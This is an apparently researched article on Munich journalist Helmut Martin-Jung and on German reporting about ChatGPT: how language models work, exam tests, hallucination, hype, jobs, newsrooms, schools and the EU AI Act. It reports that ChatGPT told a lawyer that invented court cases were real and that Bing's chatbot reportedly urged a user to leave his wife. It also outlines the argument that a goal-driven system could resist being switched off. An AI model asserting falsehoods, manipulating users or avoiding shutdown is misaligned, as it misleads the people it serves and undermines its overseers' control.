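# Helmut Martin-Jung's coverage of ChatGPT and generative AI in the Süddeutsche Zeitung

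## Who is Helmut Martin-Jung, and what was there to report from late 2022?

Helmut Martin-Jung is a journalist who has written about technology for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a national daily newspaper from Munich. He started there in the 1980s. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. After the release, newspapers in Germany and elsewhere began regularly covering generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or code on request).

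It is unclear what, if anything, Martin-Jung wrote about ChatGPT. Searches under his name found no report, interview or commentary on ChatGPT, OpenAI or a rival product, and no article of any kind from late 2022 or after. Two older articles of his on automation and AI, from 2018 and 2020, are available in full. They give some idea of how he worked before ChatGPT's release, but they aren't evidence of what he thought of it.

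The biographical facts about Martin-Jung come from two short author notes in *Ziel Zero* (2022), a special issue of the SZ's long-read magazine, SZ Langstrecke. According to one, he first wanted to be a musician, then a teacher, and ended up at the SZ in his dream job as a journalist. According to the other, he started in the 1980s and writes about technology that shapes everyday life, from the supercomputers that calculate the weather forecast to the phones on which people look it up. Both notes mention his fascination with digitalisation and artificial intelligence, so that interest predates ChatGPT. Neither gives a job title, and it is unclear whether he still writes for the paper.

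The same issue reprints five of his articles: one on the energy that data consume, two on quantum computers, and the two on automation and AI in offices. They suggest that he is a technology generalist, though five articles are a small sample.

### How a language model writes, and why it invents

Such a reporter had to explain something new to readers, the large language model, which is the kind of system ChatGPT runs on. It is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Spitzer (2023) stressed in *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the medical journal *Nervenheilkunde*, that such a network learns from examples and that nobody programs its abilities into it.

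To train the network, software first cuts an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then receives a stretch of this text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Suppose the stretch is "The Süddeutsche Zeitung comes from" and the next word in the original is "Munich". If the network gave "Munich" the probability *p*, the training program records a penalty of −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program then adjusts the weights very slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT's first model descended, has 175 billion weights.

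A network at this stage can continue a text, but it is poor at conversation. It might respond to a question with five more questions, because the training text also contains lists of questions. OpenAI therefore added a second round of training. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the program adjusted the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more probable.

When a user types a request, the network computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, and the program picks one, usually with some element of chance. It appends that token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next. If *q* is the request and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

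P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

No term in this product represents truth. True sentences often score well because the training text contains many of them and because facts that recur in it have a strong effect on the weights. When that effect is weak, the model still produces a next token. For example, a user might ask for the life story of a journalist about whom little has been published. The training text contains thousands of career notes in which "studied" tends to precede a university and "won" tends to precede a prize, so the model can fluently supply both for a person who had neither. A fluent answer that is false or invented is usually called a hallucination. The same calculation produces correct answers, so the reader cannot tell the two apart by their tone.

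A German summary by getAbstract, a company that condenses books, also explains that the models form sentences by probability and not by truth. It adds that they do not understand what they write. This second claim does not follow from the first, because predicting the next word well may require a network to learn a good deal about the things the words refer to. How much it learns has to be tested.

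Making models larger did not by itself solve the problem. Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers from the University of Oxford and OpenAI had reported that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones on their test questions. They had chosen questions that many people answer wrongly, and a larger model reproduces common errors more faithfully. The result applies to that kind of question and to the models of the time, not to larger models in general.

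### What happened from November 2022

In *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?*, published by Duden, Drösser (2024) recalls that most people had not heard of this technology before OpenAI presented ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The phrase "neue KI" ("new AI") hardly occurs before 2022 in the selection of German dailies and weeklies that the Digital Dictionary of the German Language (DWDS) evaluates, but its frequency then climbs steeply, above all in 2023.

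On 23 January 2023, Microsoft announced a new multi-year investment in OpenAI. It did not disclose the amount, which press reports put at about $10 billion. Microsoft showed what the money was for on 7 February, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared the "first day of a new race" and announced a chatbot for the company's search engine, Bing, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Culture Wars Are Coming for ChatGPT* (2023). Commentators began to expect that search engines would soon give people written answers instead of lists of links. Meanwhile, right-wing commentators in the United States accused ChatGPT of bias against conservatives.

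Hallucination became a more serious problem when chatbots moved into search, because people use search engines to find things out. Microsoft's design passed the text of web pages to the model along with the user's question. This makes the right words more probable, but the model can still invent things because it composes the answer token by token. Google ran into trouble the same week. It had announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and in the promotional material Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. The error became business news on 8 February, when Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value.

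Journalists in Munich had local experts to ask. The city's Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) collected assessments from several disciplines in *What should we make of the chatbot ChatGPT?* (2023), dated 20 February. In it, the computer scientist Albrecht Schmidt placed ChatGPT in the long history of tools that people make to ease their work.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March. That June, the political monthly Blätter ran an essay describing the enthusiasm of those weeks, when the models wrote articles in seconds, passed admission tests for elite universities, and drafted minutes, lectures and speeches for company anniversaries. The essay then turns to the warning of 29 March, an open letter in which Elon Musk and others asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

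By then German politicians wanted advice as well. On 21 April the office that assesses new technologies for the Bundestag, the German parliament, published *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023), a background paper on the basics of language models, their possible uses and their likely effects. The year's last big story about OpenAI began on 17 November, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back in the post within a week.

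### The articles and what they can show

Neither of Martin-Jung's two available articles is a commentary, in which a journalist argues his own opinion. "Langweilen darf sich der Roboter" ("The robot may be bored"), which the SZ printed on 28 March 2018, is a profile of Another Monday, a firm whose software operates other office programs as a human clerk would, filling in forms and checking fault reports. Martin-Jung explains that the "robot" is a program, not a humanoid typing in an office. He also asks the founder, Hans Martens, whether he has a bad conscience about jobs, but the article includes no second source who might have contradicted his answer.

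"Kollege KI" ("Colleague AI"), a report from 21 July 2020 on what AI will do to office jobs, draws on a broader range of sources: the head of an IT services company, a sociologist of work, a labour economist and a director at a Max Planck institute. The AI it describes evaluates X-ray images and makes decisions that people had thought impossible to automate, but it does not write text. OpenAI had presented GPT-3 less than two months earlier, and few newspapers had noticed it yet. The article does not mention language models, so even this later text offers no early verdict on the technology behind ChatGPT.

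In articles of this kind, most of the judgements belong to the people quoted. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) studied the presence of experts in German newspaper coverage of text-generating AI and distinguished performative, epistemic and evaluating experts. German grammar can help to separate a reporter's own views from those of the people he quotes, because reporters generally put what someone else has said in the subjunctive and their own statements in the indicative. In the 2018 portrait, Martens's view that companies are nowhere near ready for AI is in the subjunctive, while the aside that AI is a catchword people use all the time is in the indicative and so is probably Martin-Jung's own. In 2020, the cautious suggestion that the next push of digitalisation may come at desks rather than in factories is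 also in the indicative, although two of his interviewees had just made much the same point.

These two texts also call for care because they were reprinted in a special issue of SZ Langstrecke, an advertising publication that the SZ produced with Atos, an IT company. Its imprint disclaims the newspaper's responsibility for the content. The articles had run in the SZ earlier, and each carries its original date, so there is little reason to doubt that they are his. But the issue also contains a piece on how companies profit from the kind of office automation that Martin-Jung had portrayed in 2018. An editor filling such an issue had every reason to pick his friendlier articles and would have been unlikely to choose a sharp critique, if Martin-Jung had written one.

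The SZ's coverage of ChatGPT cannot stand in for Martin-Jung's, because the paper spread the subject over many writers. Jannis Brühl, who heads its digital and finance team, has written about AI and the large technology companies for ten years, according to Medientage München's *Jannis Brühl*. Simon Berlin covers social media and AI for the paper, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Simon Berlin (he/him)*. Max Muth has reported on digital affairs since 2018, and Journalismfund's *Max Muth* lists subjects from ransomware to the ethics of AI. In August 2023 the SZ ran a series on AI, "Wahnsinn und Methode" ("Madness and method"). One instalment was an interview with the computer scientist Julia Schnabel about medicine; Helmholtz Munich's notice of it, *Die KI wird nicht müde* (2023), does not name the interviewer.

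The long-read magazine followed with an issue on AI that November. bidt's *SZ Langstrecke on artificial intelligence* (2023) lists Brühl, the SZ's head of data science and two people from the magazine's production as the paper's speakers at the launch. Martin-Jung is not on the list, but an event programme doesn't show who wrote for the issue.

The press review Perlentaucher's *ChatGPT* contains 71 paragraphs that mention the chatbot. The twelve most recent run from April 2025 to April 2026 and name three SZ journalists: Andrian Kreye on Anthropic's payments to authors, Marie Schmidt on labels for books written by humans, and Benedikt Peters, who interviewed the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer about AI and jobs. Martin-Jung had consulted Pfeiffer for "Kollege KI" five years earlier, but his name does not appear in these twelve paragraphs. Any mention from ChatGPT's first two years would be among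 the other 59. Even if he were absent from those too, it would prove little, because Perlentaucher mainly follows culture and public debate and would leave out many reports on products and companies.

The searches under his name also left out podcasts, reprints in other papers, and PressReader, a database of newspaper editions. A reporter with his interests may well have written about ChatGPT in the SZ in those years, and finding no article is weak evidence that he did not. But it leaves no text to quote him from on the subject.

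## What did Martin-Jung write about the abilities, errors and hype of chatbots?

Without an article by Martin-Jung on chatbots, there are no claims of his about ChatGPT, Bing or Bard to check, and no way to tell whether his view changed between 2022 and 2024. The closest he comes to judging the hype is a 2018 aside about AI as a catchword.

However, a good deal of German testing and argument from those years gives an idea of what a technology reporter in Munich could have known and which judgements would have held up.

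### Exams as a measure of ability

Specialists were impressed early. Bialonski and Grieger (2023), writing for German university teachers, found ChatGPT's answers better than those of any earlier system. In the paper for the Bundestag, Albrecht called the chatbot a breakthrough in language processing. Journalists wanted something more tangible and often chose exams, because every reader understands a grade.

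Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, ran such a trial in early 2023. Two members of its AI and automation lab, Philipp Gawlik and Christian Schiffer, gave ChatGPT questions from the Bavarian Abitur, the exam that qualifies school leavers for university. Basic Thinking (2023) reported that they chose mathematics, German, history and computer science. According to an article carried by AACRAO, an American association of university registrars, the questions came from the 2022 exams and grammar-school teachers took part in the trial. ChatGPT failed a task that required it to analyse a text by the communication scholar Miriam Meckel, although text analysis was supposed to be its strength.

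According to *Künstliche Moralvorstellungen*, a column in the Luxembourg magazine *forum*, the teachers judged the program's work "mangelhaft" in all respects, a five on the German scale of one to six and a failing grade. They found the language monotonous, the answers short and the content trivial. A German teacher from Augsburg complained of "viel Gelaber", a lot of waffle. These complaints are about essays, so they are little evidence of how the program did in mathematics.

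The questions were a sound choice in one respect, because the model's training text ended in 2021 and it could not have memorised an exam from 2022. But the result applied to only one version and was soon out of date. Version 3.5 had failed in early 2023, and nearly six months later GPT-4 earned a solid 2, the second-best grade, according to the University of Passau's *Passau study shows* (2023). Both versions were called ChatGPT, and people without a paid subscription still got the older one, so for a while "ChatGPT fails the Abitur" and "ChatGPT passes the Abitur" were both true, depending on the version. An article from that spring is hard to judge unless its author named the version.

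The Passau researchers also compared essays by both versions with essays by secondary school students. The chatbot did better on every criterion, most clearly on command of language. This seems to contradict the teacher in Augsburg, but the tasks differed. The Passau essays argued a position in English on general topics, whereas the Abitur task was a close analysis of a given German text. The standards differed too, since a program can write better than a sample of students and still fall short of what an examiner expects.

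A teacher who knows that a machine wrote an essay may also mark it differently. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports a blind test. Researchers in Tübingen copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet for an undergraduate course on algorithms and data structures, and the graders marked it among the papers of 200 students. ChatGPT narrowly passed, with 20.5 of 40 points. GPT-4 would have scored about 17 percent more, roughly the level of the average student. The researchers declined to conclude that ChatGPT understood computer science, because similar questions and solved homework problems are easy to find online and may have been in its training data.

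Sometimes the result depended on how the researchers counted. The AACRAO article also covers a study in which ChatGPT took the three parts of the American medical licensing exam, where the pass mark is around 60 percent. It scored between 52.4 and 75 percent after the researchers removed ambiguous answers. With those answers included, it scored between 36.1 and 61.5 percent, which looks much more like a fail.

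All these tests concern models from 2022 and 2023. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger, and exams of this kind no longer reveal much about them. A February 2023 report that ChatGPT had failed the Abitur was correct, but a prediction that such programs would stay at that level would have been proved wrong before that year's summer holidays.

### How often the answers were wrong

Exam grades are weak evidence of whether a chatbot can be trusted with a factual question. The fullest German treatment of that problem is *ChatGPT als Recherchetool?* by Oertner (2024), a writing adviser at the university of applied sciences in Konstanz. The paper sorts chatbots' unreliable answers into twenty types and traces them to the training material, the process of generating text, and the rules that developers program in afterwards. The types range from outdated or one-sided statements to invented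 quotations and references. Even when a user asks only for a summary of a supplied text, the chatbot may add things that are not in it or turn a statement into its opposite.

In May 2023 it emerged that a New York lawyer had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had said they were.

For the error rate, Oertner relies on TruthfulQA, the test by researchers from Oxford and OpenAI whose questions many people answer wrongly. GPT-4 got about 40 percent of them wrong, while people reached 94 percent correct. Oertner considers this far from acceptable for a source of information. But the questions are deliberately misleading, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, so the figure cannot be carried over to ordinary use. If *s* is the share of such questions among everything a user asks,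 and *e* the error rate on the rest, the overall error rate is

0.4 × *s* + *e* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose one question in ten is misleading, and the model gets 40 percent of those and 2 percent of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is then 5.8 percent. These inputs are made up, and the true ones depend on the user. A model could also do well on TruthfulQA and still invent a court case.

Oertner also cites studies suggesting that newer models are less truthful than their predecessors. Her example is the TruthfulQA paper, which dates from 2021 and so cannot show how truthful GPT-4 is. In her own figures, the share of good answers rises with each new GPT model.

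Oertner's main claim is that some errors can never be repaired, because the program chooses its words partly by chance. Asked about the sights of Konstanz, a model may happen to draw the improbable word-piece "Kaiser" and, having to continue from there, name an imperial cathedral. Bamberg and Worms have one, but Konstanz does not. Developers can remove this element of chance by making the program always take the most probable token. That would prevent the Konstanz error, but the most probable continuation can also be false, so Oertner is probably right that errors of this kind cannot be ruled out completely. They may still become rarer, and their frequency matters more to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. Her figures for it describe the models of 2023.

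Oertner's claim that real source references are "technically impossible" was already too strong when the article appeared. It is true of a language model working alone, but a chatbot with web search, such as Bing's, can link to the pages it retrieved, which readers can check.

She also borrows the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without concern for whether they are true. She argues that a chatbot can neither lie nor make true statements about the world, because it knows nothing about the world. It is plausible that a chatbot can't lie, since lying means contradicting one's own beliefs. But her claim that it can't make true statements conflicts with her own definition, by which a statement is true if it matches the facts. By that definition, the sentence "Konstanz lies on Lake Constance" is true no matter who or what produced it.

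Her account of the users is more convincing. Many people trust machines to be objective, a tendency known as automation bias. They also treat anything that replies politely as a person, which researchers call the Eliza effect after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. These attitudes conflict, but both lead people to excuse errors, either as early faults in a machine they trust or as the opinions of a friendly partner. In March 2023 researchers in Stuttgart gave 307 business and business informatics students research tasks to do with ChatGPT, and most copied the output without checking it.

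The forum column opens with a few lines that ChatGPT wrote about good magazine journalism, followed by the question of whether readers would have guessed their origin. The lines include a sentence attributed to Goethe about a new light breaking through the darkness. The column doesn't give a source for the quotation or discuss whether Goethe wrote it.

### Competition and hype

Companies had reasons to present chatbots at their best. In February 2023 The Guardian found that neither Microsoft's new Bing nor Google's Bard seemed to work particularly well. Bard's mistake about the telescope became famous, but Microsoft's presentation also contained errors, including wrong figures from a financial report by the clothing company Gap. These errors came to light only about a week later, when an outsider checked.

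Both companies had chosen their own examples and still got facts wrong, so a demonstration was weak evidence even of the product's best performance. Longer use exposed other faults. Bing's chatbot reportedly urged one user to leave his wife, and Microsoft restricted it that same month because it had become abusive. Martin-Jung's 2018 profile of an automation firm had relied on the founder's account, but relying on the companies' accounts of their chatbots would have served readers badly.

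European rivals were harder to judge because fewer people used their products. The French company Mistral had started in spring 2023. Germany's hope was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that announced more than $500 million in funding that November, but funding reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how well a company's models work.

In *Die zermalmende Macht des KI-Konformismus*, a guest commentary for the Swiss newspaper NZZ, Schneider (2023) mocked the "childlike admiration" for ChatGPT among the German public and experts, and above all among journalists. The charge, if fair, applies to Martin-Jung's profession, but not to everyone at his newspaper. In an SZ article from the same weeks about ChatGPT's energy use, Landwehr (2023) described the training as simple and brutal, going through millions of items again and again, and called it "digital dull-wittedness" ("digitaler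 Stumpfsinn"). Martin-Jung did not write this article, though he had written about the energy that data consume.

Schneider was as dramatic as the people he mocked, calling ChatGPT a "Trojan bomb" that would devastate culture and science. The forum column, from about the same time, described ChatGPT as about as dangerous to humanity as a rusty Nokia 3310. Both writers were very confident, though ChatGPT had been on the market for only a few months.

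In a text from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), the computer scientist Alexander Pretschner objected that calls to rein in AI often assume it can already do everything. He considered this plainly false, although he found the progress of recent years breathtaking. He explained that warnings and advertising can sound alike because the people making such statements earn their money with AI and the drama is good for business. He would rather ask what AI can do, in which context and how well.

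Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later declared that "we are now in the singularity", the point at which machines advance so fast that people can no longer foresee what follows. Dengel called for a sober assessment in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, an opinion piece for the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and noted that OpenAI is among the companies driving the development hardest.

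Pretschner and Dengel both give a good reason to ask for evidence when a company makes large claims, but a commercial interest does not make a claim false. Anyone who dismissed OpenAI's promises as sales talk in February 2023, citing the failed Abitur as proof, had to reconsider when GPT-4 later got a grade of 2.

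## What did Martin-Jung write about work, media, education and rules for AI?

Two available articles by Martin-Jung touch on office work, and both predate ChatGPT. In 2020 he guessed that office work might be automated next. He was thinking of image analysis and automated decisions, but the guess fits a program that drafts letters even better. In the 2018 profile, he raised job losses only in a question to the founder. Searches found nothing by him on newsrooms, schools, the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, the European Union's AI Act or long-term danger, so the discussion of those subjects below relies on other people's arguments and evidence.

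### Office jobs

In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2023), Kellermann and Markert take it as given that automation has reached office work. Their essay appeared in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (APuZ), the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. They write that for most of the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution, machines reorganised the production of physical goods but did not affect cognitive work until digitalisation.

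Estimates of how much work language models could affect depend on how the effect is defined. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023), from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, called a task exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. By that definition, about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Well-paid occupations tended to be more exposed than badly paid ones, the reverse of what people had come to expect from automation. The paper gave no timeline for these changes.

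Exposure isn't the same as job loss. Suppose AI can help with a share *a* of the hours in an occupation and saves a fraction *r* of those hours. The same output then needs only 1 − *a* × *r* of the old working time, so employment holds steady if customers buy

1 / (1 − *a* × *r*)

times as much as before. With half the hours affected and 40 percent of them saved, the work takes 80 percent of the old time, and demand would have to grow by a quarter to keep everyone busy. That may happen in programming, where companies have long wanted more software than they could pay for. It is harder to imagine for the letters an insurance company sends out.

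Early evidence suggested that beginners would gain the most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, while the most experienced agents gained little. The suggestions passed on what the best agents already did. This helps novices only as long as their employer still wants the same number of agents.

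Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist, took up the worry about replacement in the same journal. In her APuZ essay (2023), she writes that it is one of the questions AI experts hear most often, usually followed by which jobs will go, and that people were already asking both about the computers of the early 1980s. The fear did not come true then, but that is only a weak reason for calm now, because language models do not face the obstacle that stopped the earlier systems. Programmers in the 1980s had to write an expert's rules into the machine by hand, which was slow and failed in unforeseen cases, while a language model picks up its abilities from text.

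It is hard to establish how many jobs AI has eliminated since then. In the United States, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, has tracked since 2023 how many job cuts companies attribute to AI. The count is a poor measure of the total effect because it relies on what employers announce. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to having hired too many people, which inflates the number. The count also misses companies that stop replacing employees who leave, which would affect beginners most.

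German companies adopted ChatGPT more slowly than their employees did at home. According to *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, an interim assessment by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, Germany has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other country in Europe. But its companies were still experimenting with the technology more than using it strategically. Those that were further along tended to be large, already highly digitalised and in knowledge-intensive industries. This slow adoption is a reason not to read the American exposure figures as a short-term forecast for Munich.

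### Newspapers

Journalists writing about AI and work were also writing about their own jobs. Simon Hurtz, an author in the SZ's digital team, did so openly in a 2023 essay for tendenz, the magazine of Bavaria's media regulator. He asks what people can do that machines have not mastered, and expects generative AI in particular to change a great deal. The list of such abilities keeps shrinking. In early 2023 a journalist could have named writing a well-argued essay, but within months GPT-4 was writing good ones. A more lasting answer would have to rest on things other than skill with words, such as having been at the scene, or being someone a source trusts and a court can hold liable.

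That June, the tabloid Bild became the German debate's example of who might lose work to AI. Its publisher, Axel Springer, told staff that it would part with colleagues whose tasks AI or digital processes would take over, including page editors and proofreaders. But Bild was also closing regional offices and merging regional editions, so it is hard to say how many of these jobs AI replaced and how many would have gone anyway.

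In April 2023 the celebrity magazine *Die Aktuelle* ran an "interview" with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver who has not been seen in public since his skiing accident in 2013. A chatbot had written the answers, but the magazine revealed this only at the end of the article. The publisher, Funke, apologised and dismissed the editor-in-chief. In the same month dpa, Germany's largest news agency, published guidelines that require a person to make the final decision on AI-assisted material. The agency also promised to disclose when AI alone has produced something.

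Disclosure was proposed as the remedy from the start, but readers tend to trust a labelled text less, and a writer who doesn't disclose the use of AI avoids that loss of trust. By 2025 the industry was asking how to introduce the tools. *Prompte Redaktion?*, a white paper on German media companies by Burchardt, Schmeier and Schmitt, devotes a chapter to strategic advice on introducing AI, under the motto that AI is only a tool, "but what a tool!"

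In June 2026 German media argued over undisclosed AI texts in two respected newspapers, the Berlin *Tagesspiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The problem now extended beyond gossip magazines such as *Die Aktuelle*. One proposal was to run articles through software that detects machine-written text. Leclere (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus*, an article for the left-wing daily taz, rejected such software as a solution. She argued that the temptation to use AI comes from structural problems in journalism, which call for structural remedies.

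The arithmetic was on her side for a long time. Let *p* be the share of articles that a machine wrote, *t* the share of these that a detector catches, and *f* the share of human articles that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged article really comes from a machine is then

*p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and said it caught 26 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. If one article in ten came from a machine, only 24 percent of the flagged articles would be machine-written, so about three of every four accused journalists would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

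Detectors have improved much since then, and the best now rarely flag a longer human-written text as machine-written. That weakens the statistical objection but not Leclere's. A detector can show that a machine phrased a commentary, but not whether the journalist had checked the facts or held the opinion, and it doesn't reduce the workload that made the shortcut attractive. A newspaper could still reasonably use one as a deterrent while it works on those problems.

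### Schools

German education ministries had to react faster than newspapers because pupils were already using ChatGPT. In February 2023, North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, sent its schools guidance that allowed ChatGPT and treated it as something pupils should learn to handle. A large group led by the Munich computer scientist Enkelejda Kasneci took a similar position that spring in *ChatGPT for Good?*. The group argued that teachers would save time preparing exercises and that pupils would get individual feedback, which a teacher with thirty pupils has no time to give. It also warned that learners might rely on the model and stop working things out for themselves. It wanted teachers and pupils to learn how the systems work and where they fail.

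APuZ included an essay on school by Nuxoll, and the issue's editorial proposed much the same remedy for society as a whole. It argued that, alongside regulation, the most important step is to teach people a "mündigen" use of AI, one based on independent judgment. This is hard to disagree with, but in 2023 nobody could show that it worked. Even the Stuttgart students, who were adults at university, mostly copied ChatGPT's output without checking it.

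A better test appeared in 2025. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school into three groups in mathematics lessons. After the teacher's explanation, one group practised with only a textbook and notes. Another could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes for each problem. All the pupils then sat an exam without any help.

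During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the tutor version by 127 percent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had used only their books, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group. Many users of the ordinary chatbot had evidently asked for the solution and copied it, and they did not notice they had learned less.

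This supports the worry about dependence and suggests that warning pupils may matter less than how the program behaves when they ask it for the answer. The tutor only avoided the damage, but a Harvard study was more encouraging. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported that physics students learned about twice as much with a carefully built AI tutor as in a well-taught class, and in less time. These were motivated students at a selective university working through two lessons, so the result may not carry over to a class of fifteen-year-olds.

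The pupils' trouble in the Turkish experiment was that they had not practised. The experiment used a 2023 model, which got only about half of the problems right. A current model would rarely give a wrong solution, but that would make copying more rewarding.

### The pause, the law and long-term danger

The open letter of March 2023 asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with untruth, whether they should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should develop minds that might eventually replace them. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily.

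Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had warned about language models before ChatGPT existed, replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and passed over present harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They had a point about emphasis, though the letter also mentioned propaganda and jobs. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that compiles open training data, called instead for a publicly funded supercomputing centre where researchers could build large models in the open. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

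German writers were often suspicious of claims about long-term danger. *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?* (Budrich and Esser, 2023) observed that a public caught between doomsday and enthusiasm was giving computing power human traits, mostly bad ones, above all hunger for power and the wish to impose one's own interests on everyone else. This is a fair description of the headlines. The more careful argument for danger, however, is that a system pursuing almost any goal can do so better with more resources and without being switched off, so it could come into conflict with people without resenting them or hungering for power. People disagree about whether real systems would pursue goals that single-mindedly.

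On 1 December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Science Media Center Germany (2023) held a press briefing on artificial general intelligence and alignment. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and alignment is the attempt to make such systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The panel consisted of the media ethicist Jessica Heesen and the AI researchers Holger Hoos, Kristian Kersting and Marcus Liwicki. The briefing gave technology reporters a starting point for writing about long-term danger without relying on OpenAI.

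The APuZ editorial ends more optimistically, arguing that whether AI does good or harm is in our hands because the machine learns from us and not the other way round. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a few companies chose the training data and, as the editorial concedes, a machine that learns from people also learns their prejudices. The editorial cites predictive policing and the scoring of citizens by their behaviour as worrying cases.

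The EU did act on these two. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring and bans predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. The Act's basic design sorts AI systems by purpose and places heavier duties on riskier uses, such as choosing job applicants. ChatGPT did not fit this design because the same program can write a birthday poem or assess a job application. Legislators therefore added duties for the general-purpose models behind such programs, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

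Germany nearly prevented this in November 2023, when its government joined France and Italy in asking for a code of conduct without penalties for these models. They were concerned about European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and argued that strict rules would burden newcomers more than the large American companies, which can afford the lawyers. Supporters of binding rules replied that small firms building products on a model cannot repair faults inside it, so whoever trained the model must be responsible. In December the negotiators mostly agreed with the supporters, and the threshold spared smaller developers the strictest duties.

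The Act is milder for newspapers. It requires disclosure when AI has generated a text that informs the public on matters of public interest, a duty originally scheduled for August 2026. But it exempts texts that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper could therefore legally print a machine-written commentary without a label if its editors read it first.
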